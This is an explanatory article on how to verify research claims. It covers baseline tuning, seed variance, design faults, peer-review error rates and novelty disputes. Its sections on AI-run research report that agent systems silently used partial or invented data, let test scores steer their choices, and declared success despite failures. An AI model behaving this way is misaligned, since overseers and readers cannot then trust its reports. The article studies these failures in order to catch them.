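For the second check, it helps to know how many settings the author tried for each method, over what range, and which data they used to choose the best one. A best value at the edge of the range suggests that a better one lies outside it. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in 64 papers on LoRA variants. They found that 46 used a fixed learning rate and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank (the size of the added matrices) together.

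Methods can need very different settings, so using the same ones for all of them can make a comparison unfair, even though authors often present this as a sign of fairness. Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rates for ordinary LoRA and one of its variants differed by a factor of ten, so a shared rate would have favoured whichever method it suited. When they tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants separately, all ten reached peak scores within 1–2% of one another.

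An author can also tune the baseline more thoroughly than the method being tested. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains only on a model's correct answers. The simpler method was run with nine combinations of settings in each of three experiments, for 27 runs, while reinforcement learning used one published recipe with no search. If reinforcement learning still does better, poor tuning of the simpler method is unlikely to be the reason. This design takes little work to check because the paper needs to document only one search.

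### Gains that could be luck

Randomness also enters after training, because language models usually pick their words partly at random when they answer test questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by running nine models on three mathematics tests with 20 seeds each, without retraining. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, most of all on the small tests. The American competition AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one extra right answer adds 3.3 points.

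Running one model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

They then re-evaluated published models under the same conditions, choosing suitable settings for each. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and four versions that other teams trained further with reinforcement learning. The last column comes from the published standard deviations and ten runs per model. As a rough guide, a gain of less than two standard errors could easily be luck.

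| Model | Average score and standard deviation | Gain over the original | Standard error of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

The developers of the three Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain held up, including on other tests.

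Whether reinforcement learning appeared to work also depended on which version of a model served as the baseline. It clearly improved models that had received only basic training, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, from 64.3% to as much as 79.4% on MATH-500. But that model's developers had already released a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.9%.

Measuring how much a result depends on the training run requires repeating the training, not just the evaluation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs that trained a model to reason in Greek, using the same recipe and changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and that spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe tested in the paper. The model from the low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and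 3% for the other two, so formatting may explain some of the difference.

The imagined paper does fairly well on this check. If both methods have a standard deviation of 1.2 points across training runs, the standard error of the gap is

1.2 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.76

and the 95% interval for the 2.8-point gain goes from roughly 1 to 4.5 points. With one run of each method, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the same gain would be unconvincing.

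This calculation assumes that the author didn't pick the winning runs. Suppose the learning rate made no difference, and the AI system averaged five runs at each of twenty rates and reported the best average. That average would be about 1.0 point above the true score by luck alone. The baseline used only one rate, so its score isn't inflated in this way. To remove this bias, the author can choose the rate on separate validation problems and then report new runs with different seeds.

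### What happened when people retuned the baseline

#### Faster ways to train language models

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models, and many papers have claimed that a newer one trains them up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on about 20 to 160 tokens of text per parameter.

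The researchers tuned each optimiser separately. Starting from settings close to those its inventors had used, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value only if it reduced the model's prediction error by more than a small threshold. They repeated this until no change met the threshold. Tuning every hyperparameter this way took too much computation on larger models, so they identified the ones that needed retuning as models grew and tuned only those. For the largest models, they predicted good settings from the smaller ones. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters confirmed that the predicted settings were nearly as good as the best it found.

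They defined the speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given error, divided by the amount the new optimiser needs. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and the new optimiser needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

Several earlier papers had used AdamW settings taken from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as those claimed for many rival optimisers. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was about 1.1 times as fast, with no improvement on downstream tests. The inventors of one rival, Soap, had tuned AdamW independently, and the 1.4-fold speedup they claimed was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

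So the newer optimisers did help, but much less than claimed. Wen and colleagues also predict that Muon, one of the best, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though they tested no models above 1.2 billion.

In another large comparison from the same year, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Mars did better than Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Most of the other team's tuning used much smaller batches, which suited its hardware. This is only one side's explanation, but it is plausible, and it means that a fair comparison on one set of machines may not hold on another.

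#### A bug that affected only the baseline

Researchers usually teach a language model to reason in two stages, first supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning. Several teams claimed better results from mixing the two. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the apparent advantage to software faults.

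The main bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, DeepSpeed can split a batch of examples into pieces and add up the corrections from each. With one memory-saving option switched on, only the first piece's corrections reached the optimiser. A smaller bug in another library gave some examples the wrong weight. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the method they were compared against.

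Limozin and colleagues fixed the two bugs one at a time, with three training runs for each version. Fixing both raised the average score after supervised fine-tuning from 48.3 to 54.0. The ordinary two-stage recipe, which adds reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. With a different starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, the two-stage recipe led 43.7 to 21.5.

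One mixed method had a weak supervised fine-tuning baseline for another reason. Its developers had trained the baseline with a tenth of the learning rate that the other teams used. Better settings raised the baseline's score by 5.5 points and cut the method's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

This re-examination isn't entirely even-handed either. Limozin and colleagues rebuilt only two of the five mixed methods and took the other scores from the published papers. They ran each rebuilt method once, with its original settings, and got lower scores than its inventors had reported. On tests outside mathematics, one mixed method remained ahead, at 62.5 to 59.9. The bugs are the best-supported part of the evidence. A separate implementation of the same baseline scored 53.8, almost exactly what the repaired version did, so training the baseline once in different software would have been an easy way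 to spot the problem.

### The price of a fair retuning

The imagined paper ran its baseline at only one learning rate. To make the comparison fair, someone would have to try the baseline at the same twenty rates as the new method, pick the best rate on validation problems, and run both methods five more times with new seeds. Each run costs $12 for the small model and $10,800 for the large one, at the prices used earlier for re-running the paper.

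| Item | Runs | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline at 20 learning rates | 20 | 96 GPU-hours, $240 | 86,400 GPU-hours, $216,000 |
| New runs of both methods | 10 | 48 GPU-hours, $120 | 43,200 GPU-hours, $108,000 |
| Six expert hours at $80 | | $480 | $480 |
| Total | 30 | $840 | $324,480 |

The six hours are an assumption: one hour to read the configuration and choose a range, two to adapt the code, one to deal with failed runs and two to interpret the results. If the baseline has a bug, finding it could take days.

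The AI system also needed 30 runs to produce the claim, 20 to tune its own method and 10 for the reported results. The check therefore uses as much computing as the original experiment. On the small model, the expert's time costs more than the computing. The $840 total is three-quarters of the average $1,120 that the FARS system spent on a complete paper.

When a paper is cheaper to produce, checking it costs more relative to producing it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) gives a cost of about $10 to $15 per paper for one version of an earlier system, The AI Scientist, running on models from 2024. Repeating the experiments in such a paper might need far less computing, but six hours of an expert's time would still cost at least 32 times as much as producing the paper.

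Twenty runs are enough only because this example has one important hyperparameter. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gave each algorithm 200 trials on every dataset. On simulated control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms could still change with further tuning. The other team's optimiser comparison used about 30,000 GPU-hours for 2,900 models, or roughly 10 GPU-hours each. About 750 of those models used AdamW, the baseline. If they were of average size, tuning and testing the baseline alone took nearly 7,800 GPU-hours, or about $19,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

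A checker can often spend less. If the baseline reaches 64% at the fifth learning rate, five new runs at that rate may be enough to show that the claimed gain is doubtful, and the checker can then skip the other fifteen rates. Confirming the gain takes the full search. For the large model, the checker could tune small versions, use the results to predict the full-size settings, as Wen and colleagues did, and train only the final ten runs at full size. If the prediction holds, that would cut the computing bill from $324,000 to a little over $108,000.

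## Judging whether an experiment can support its claim

If somebody retunes the baseline in the imagined paper and the 2.8-point gain survives, then the model trained on easy problems first does score higher on the benchmark. But the paper also claims that the order of the problems caused the gain, and that the gain reflects better mathematical reasoning. To judge whether the experiment supports each claim, a reviewer asks whether the result would have been different if that claim were false.

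Bayes' rule shows how much a design fault can weaken the evidence from an experiment. Suppose a reviewer starts out 50% confident in a claim, and the experiment would show a gain 90% of the time if the claim were true. If it would show a gain only 5% of the time when the claim is false, seeing one raises the reviewer's confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. If a design fault would produce a gain 80% of the time even when the claim is false, confidence rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. This can happen even if the faulty experiment's code has no bugs and its output is the same as the sound experiment's.

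Negative results need the same check. With one training run per method, the standard error of the gap between methods was 1.7 points. If ordering the problems added 2 points, such an experiment would find a statistically significant gain only about 22% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that ordering doesn't help.

### How a design goes wrong

Data leakage alone can produce a gain. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test problems are also in the training data, and most of them are hard. The easy-first model trains on most of these 50 near the end, so it may memorize them better than the baseline, which trains on them at random points. If it answers 28 more of them correctly than the baseline for this reason, that would account for the whole 2.8-point gain.

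A missing control is a comparison that nobody ran. The imagined paper compares easy-first order only with random order. If hardest-first order gave the same gain, starting with easy problems could not be the reason, and grouping similar problems together might be enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe an AI agent that studied how to control a language model's persona. Its main claim no longer held once it ran the missing control, which gave a rival method the same training budget.

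Confounding means that something else changed along with the factor under test. Hard problems tend to have long solutions, so sorting by difficulty probably also sorts by length. The easy-first model finishes its training on long solutions and may then write more steps in the test, which could raise its score regardless of how hard the problems are. A typical medical case is a trial where doctors can steer healthier patients towards the new drug, since those patients would do better even if the drug were useless.

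A benchmark may also measure something other than what is claimed. The easy-first model might only have become better at giving its answer in the expected format. In the persona study, the agent measured verbosity with a fixed list of words, and an AI reviewer asked whether the list was picking up the topic instead. The agent also trained a model on a harmless tone and found that the model did nothing harmful. The reviewer called this "close to definitional", because the test could hardly have come out any other way.

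Selective reporting hides how many opportunities the author had to get a positive result by chance. Suppose the system tested eight orderings against the baseline, each at the usual 5% significance level, and none of them makes any difference. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, about 34%. A reader who sees only the winning ordering would think this probability was 5%.

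### Why these faults take longer to find than bugs

A checker who reads every line of code will at least look at any error in it, but a missing control isn't written down anywhere. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to think of the hard-first run, work out what it might show, and notice that the paper doesn't include it.

Judging whether an experiment can support its claim takes knowledge of the field. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an AI-written plan to train a system called Dreamer on a fixed set of recorded frames. Dreamer needs to learn online, collecting new data while it trains, so the experiment's design was wrong. Someone who had never used Dreamer would probably find the plan reasonable.

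Sometimes even an expert can't find the fault, because the evidence isn't in the paper. A results table that reports one ordering looks the same whether the system tried one ordering or eight. To tell which happened, the reviewer needs the logs, including those from runs the author discarded.

Confirming a suspicion can also be expensive. A one-line test exposed the scoring function that ignored blank answers, but finding out whether hard-first order gives the same gain requires training five more models. At the prices used earlier, that costs $60 for the small model and $54,000 for the large one.

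### Errors planted in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, measured how often reviewers notice faults like these. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Not everyone reviewed all three, and *Keep calm and carry on* gives between 418 and 522 reviewers per paper.

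| Paper | Major errors found, on average, out of nine | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2.58 | 71% |
| Second | 2.71 | 70% |
| Third | 3.0 | 67% |

Reviewers found biased randomisation, the fault that lets healthier patients end up on the new drug, more often than any other error. Even so, only a little over 60% of reviewers who rejected the papers found it, and fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. One plausible reason is that medical reviewers learn to check the description of randomisation in the methods section, while judging the context requires knowing what other researchers have done.

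Reviewers found about a third of the serious errors, although they weren't especially hasty. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviews took an average of 109 minutes in the untrained group and 117 minutes in the trained groups.

These counts understate what reviewers could have found, because some stop once they have found enough to reject a paper. In a separate BMJ test, the editor Richard Smith put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom reported more than five. One of them later explained in Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted. His review would have scored three out of eight, even though it gave the editor enough information to reject the paper. But early stopping can't fully explain the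 result of the larger trial, since the reviewers who did not reject the papers found even fewer errors.

Inattention probably explains some of it. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions another study, in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. A reader can often spot a discrepancy by comparing two parts of the same report, without having to imagine a missing experiment.

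Using more reviewers helps. If all nine errors were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, three reviewers who each found 29% would together find about 64%. In practice they would find fewer, because several of them would report the same obvious error.

Training peer reviewers made little lasting difference. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* that the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average soon after training, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later, the benefit was gone. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

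### Faults in research run by AI systems

Reviewers of machine-learning papers may do better or worse than the BMJ's. But reviewers of AI-run research have an advantage, because the system can keep a log of everything it tried.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an artificial task that neither could have seen before. Each system had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. To catch leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score meant something was wrong.

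The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, though it hadn't used the test labels. Its papers sometimes didn't disclose the change in data. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two runs and didn't disclose it.

The researchers also checked how each system chose which experiment to pursue. They gave it five candidates, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, with test scores in the same order. They then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored the test data, as it should when choosing, would have kept picking the same candidate.

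| System and candidate | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Laboratory, best candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst candidate | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best candidate | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst candidate | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores influenced both systems' choice, and the effect was much larger for The AI Scientist v2. It also chose from the easiest group of benchmarks more often when the researchers showed it the best previous score on each benchmark (47.1% of its choices, up from 18.0%). Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were. The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately picked flattering metrics, but the choice of metric could depend on which one the instructions mentioned first.

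#### What the logs add

The researchers then had a language model look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which contained it.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

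Guessing would have scored 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. A human expert might learn more from it. The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, including the leakage. These may be easier to find in code than faults that arise naturally.

Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. If one project in five had a given fault, the auditor would correctly flag about 157 out of 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 240, so a person would still have to investigate every flag.

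#### Good engineering and a weak design

An experiment with complete logs can still have an unsound design. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for computing. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

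One agent had to design a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model started from. It tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found no advantage in any, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The experiment would have had the same result even if a seventh, untested statistic worked. The agent had also relied mostly on artificial changes to the data, so the six might have done better or worse on real changes.

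Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. A reviewer looking only for selective reporting or invented results would have passed both papers. Finding the real faults required people who had spent months on the same questions and took them days, which is why the study covers only two papers. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections but mixed them in with minor ones.

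The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The organisers retried one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. The results are so far better evidence of what a design review involves than of what the best systems can do.

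#### Summaries that reported success

Trehan and Chopra used older models to attempt four papers from start to finish, and three attempts failed. In one of the failed attempts, the system used a single seed. In at least one case, it still compared methods even though the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks. A baseline that weak is almost certainly broken, so beating it is not evidence that a method works.

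A conference for AI-written research accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including the fourth paper. Three AI reviewers and one human had read the paper, and it had passed a code audit. Yet during that project the system had failed to notice degenerate output until a person stepped in. Across the four attempts, models tended to declare success despite clear failures. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluation step, which relied on the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs. They advise checking the raw logs and original outputs.

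### What to request, and when to stop

A reviewer can work through a paper in the order below. The times are guesses for the imagined paper and assume the reviewer is a specialist in the field.

| Step | Material needed | Expert time | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Write down the claim and a result that would count against it | Abstract and methods | 15 minutes | The experiment could have gone against the claim | Whether something else produced the result |
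| 2. List other explanations and look for a control for each | The whole paper | 1 to 2 hours | The paper deals with the explanations the reviewer thought of | Explanations the reviewer didn't think of |
| 3. Compare the reported runs with all the runs | Original plan, list of every run, raw logs | 1 to 2 hours | The author didn't pick the result for its test score | Runs missing from the logs |
| 4. Search the training data for test problems and read a sample of raw outputs | Data and saved outputs | 1 hour, plus a few minutes of machine time | No obvious leakage or broken output | Reworded copies, and problems the model saw before this experiment |
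| 5. Run the most important missing control | Code and computing time | 2 hours, plus $60 of computing for the small model or $54,000 for the large one | The most serious rival explanation is unlikely | The remaining explanations |

The reviewer should ask for all the material at the start, since waiting for it may take longer than reading it. The first two steps need only the paper and can end the review before any logs arrive. A reviewer who knew the subject could probably have rejected the detector paper on those two steps alone. It also helps to list the other explanations before reading the author's discussion, which will focus on the ones the author thought of.

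For step 3, the reviewer needs the failed and abandoned runs as well as the successful ones. A human researcher may have deleted them months ago, but an AI system can save them automatically. If its operator can't supply them, the reviewer can reasonably treat the number of attempts as unknown and ask for new runs on fresh test problems. The reviewer can also compare the logs with the original plan to see whether the system changed the experiment partway through. In one of Trehan and Chopra's failed attempts, the coding agent ran into time limits with 1% of the training done and switched to a simpler method, so it was no longer testing the original idea.

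A reviewer who only has to decide whether to rely on the paper can stop at the first fault that leaves the claim unsupported. If the logs for the imagined paper contain eight orderings, all scored on the test problems, the reviewer can ask for new runs without first looking for leakage. A reviewer who wants to help the author repair the paper should finish at least the first four steps, or the author may fix one fault and resubmit the paper with another still in it.

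Reviewers who find no errors have a harder time knowing when to stop. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of containing one serious error, and a reviewer would find that error 30% of the time, roughly the rate in the BMJ trial. If the reviewer finds nothing, the probability that the paper is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to read the paper closely, but not for someone about to spend $108,000 on training with the new method.

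The later steps are worth doing if they cost less than the mistake they might prevent. Spending $54,000 on one control for the large model may be too much. The reviewer could instead ask for the hard-first run on the small model, or ask the author to claim only that easy-first order beat random order on this benchmark.

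## Judging what a result means and whether it is new

Suppose the imagined paper passes every check so far. The code matches the written method, a rerun gives the same numbers, the gain remains after the baseline is retuned, and training on hard problems first gives no gain. A reader still has to decide whether the paper's conclusion follows from these results, whether the finding is new, and whether it matters. These questions need separate answers, because a sound conclusion might already be in a ten-year-old paper or be of no use to anyone. No program can reliably make these judgements, and experts who look at the same material often disagree.

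### A correct table and two claims

Whether a conclusion follows depends on how much it claims. An example comes from Kosmos, an AI system that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes reports on its findings. The paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the system's statements with experts' verdicts on them.

In one report, Kosmos analysed data from mice. Experimenters had activated neurons that lower body temperature in two groups, then let one group cool down and kept the other warm. They didn't activate the neurons in a control group. Kosmos calculated how much of one kind of membrane fat was polyunsaturated, because polyunsaturated fat keeps cell membranes fluid in the cold.

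| Group | Average polyunsaturated share |
| --- | --- |
| Cooled mice | 31.0% |
| Control group | 30.6% |
| Mice kept warm | 30.0% |

The table supports the narrow claim that the share was higher in the cooled mice than in the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant. But Kosmos also concluded that the shift pointed to an adaptation to cold, in which mice help keep their membranes working by remodeling them.

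An expert who was told to assume the numbers were correct still rejected this broader claim. The control group fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. If cold caused the change, the warm mice should resemble the control group, but about 0.6 of the 1.0-point gap comes from the warm mice falling below it. The expert also doubted that such a small difference could preserve a membrane and noted that other changes might cancel it.

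The same experiment did support another interpretation. Two substances, betaine and carnosine, rose together only in the cooled mice. Kosmos attributed this to temperature rather than to the activated neurons. The expert accepted that because both groups of mice had activated neurons and differed only in temperature. A reviewer can test other interpretations the same way, by looking for a comparison that rules out the main alternative.

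The imagined paper's conclusion about reasoning is also broader than its table supports. The author can test more models and other kinds of reasoning problems, or spend five minutes narrowing the claim.

### How often the interpretations were right

Expert scientists assessed 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They had the report and the dataset, but Mitchener and colleagues withheld the code and papers behind each statement. The counts by type below are calculated from the published percentages.

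| Type of statement | Statements | What the expert did | Accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 55 | Repeated the analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | Looked for support in published work | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | Judged the inference, taking the results as correct | 57.9% |

Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate, but only 57.9% of the interpretations were. Mitchener and colleagues think the interpretations did worse because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The experts took the underlying results as correct, so the 57.9% overstates how often a result and its interpretation both hold. If the results are right 85.5% of the time and the two kinds of error are independent, both hold only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50).

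The sample is small, with 11 of 19 interpretations accurate, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%. Edison Scientific, the company that built Kosmos, ran the evaluation and chose the three reports as representative. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, so the experts judged some statements in a clearer form than an ordinary reader would see. Newer systems may interpret results better than Kosmos, which dates from 2025.

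Mitchener and colleagues assume that a person needs two hours for one data analysis. An average Kosmos report contains three or four narratives, each with 25 claims that rest on eight or nine of the system's analyses and literature searches. If redoing each analysis or search took two hours, a full check would take roughly 16 to 18 hours per narrative, or 48 to 72 hours per report. At the accuracy reported in the study, the check would find about five wrong claims in each narrative.

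Judging an interpretation requires no new analysis, so it may take only minutes once the results are secure, but it needs a specialist. The expert who rejected the membrane claim had to know roughly how large a change in fats it takes to affect a membrane.

### Different conclusions from the same data

One expert's approval would be more reassuring if other experts usually agreed. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) tested whether they do, using one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts received each claim along with the original data. Each of the 457 analysts used whatever method they thought best and reported a single conclusion.

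Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. But the analysts unanimously supported only 34 of the 100 claims. Nearly half of the claims from experiments had unanimous support, compared with under a third of those from observational data. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert didn't agree with the original conclusion more often, and neither did those with larger datasets.

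A single confirmation is therefore weak evidence of consensus. If a reader asks one analyst and that analyst confirms the original conclusion, the chance that all the others would too is about 0.34 / 0.74, or 46%.

More analysts per claim would probably have found more disagreement, but some analysts may have wanted to find something different from the published result. Disagreement doesn't make a claim wrong, and for 80 of the 100 claims, more than half of the analysts supported the original conclusion.

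Sometimes analysts disagree because they are answering different questions. In an earlier project, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, sociologists who re-examined the project identified four interpretations of the research question. Authors can avoid some of this disagreement with little effort by stating their claims more precisely.

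Specifying a question precisely doesn't remove all the variation in analysts' conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. Across nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, including one on football, the conclusions still varied widely, even among the 67% of runs that passed a check by an AI auditor.

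Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and strongly encouraging others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analysts who found support differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Many of the runs that searched for support failed the audit, but the instructions still affected results among the runs that passed. A reviewer of an AI-run analysis should therefore ask for the exact instructions as well as the data and code.

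### Two committees, one paper

Conference reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as validity. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers from 2021.

| Outcome | Papers |
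| --- | --- |
| Both committees accepted the paper | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted it | 203 |
| Both rejected it | 462 |
| The authors withdrew it after the first reviews | 118 |

The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. If they had accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. In the 2014 experiment, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%).

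Part of the disagreement comes from having to set a cutoff. Counting many of the borderline cases as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. But excluding withdrawn papers, which were all counted as agreement, raises it from 23% to 27%.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014. After they corrected for reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

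After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had led committees that reached different decisions on the same paper what had happened. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found close prior work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed.

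When reviewers disagree because some of them missed an earlier paper, the one who found it can settle the matter fairly easily by showing it to the others. When they disagree about how much a contribution is worth, more evidence may not change anyone's mind. Adding reviewers then gives a better picture of how opinion is divided but may not produce a verdict.

Either way, checking takes more time because a reader can't rely on a single review. For illustration, if three reviewers each spend four hours on a careful review and another two discussing their differences, one paper takes 18 hours of work instead of four. The experiment added about 10% to the conference's reviewing workload because a tenth of the papers were reviewed twice.

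### Solutions that already existed

One earlier paper with the same result is enough to refute a claim of novelty. Confirming the claim is almost impossible, because a search that finds no such paper may have missed one.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and partial answers to eleven others. GPT-5 had found them in existing papers. According to The Decoder, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing these problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil's post soon disappeared, and the OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted their mistake.

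The search was useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and that his problems are scattered across many sources. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open, and mathematicians had wasted effort on some of these that somebody else had solved. Scientific American reports that AI tools have since helped to change the status of about 100 problems to "solved", mostly by finding existing work.

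Later claims of new solutions have also needed correction. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) covers Erdős problems that AI systems worked on with little human involvement. Of 81 results that at first seemed new, 24 (30%) turned out to have comparable earlier work, and that number may rise as people keep looking. In a separate project that addressed 13 problems, five solutions seemed new and eight were already in the literature. A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new, since the kernel also accepts proofs of known theorems.

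For the imagined paper, the reviewer first has to identify what is supposed to be new. Training on easy examples first is an old idea in machine learning, so only the method of ranking the problems or the result for this kind of model could be new. The reviewer then searches for earlier work under several names, because researchers in other fields may use different terms. An AI system can suggest papers in minutes, but a person has to read the closest ones. At 15 minutes each, ten papers take two and a half hours.

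### New theorems and uncredited ideas

A theorem can be new even if the main idea of its proof is not. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results from an internal version of its model Astra, each with a Lean proof, so the dispute that followed was not mainly about correctness. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, OpenAI originally claimed in its announcement that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

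Mathematicians disputed this for two of the results. One gives a better limit on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the paper presented it as its own. The other settles a long-standing question about groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that interact in an organised way. It shows that at least one group is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a particular way. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

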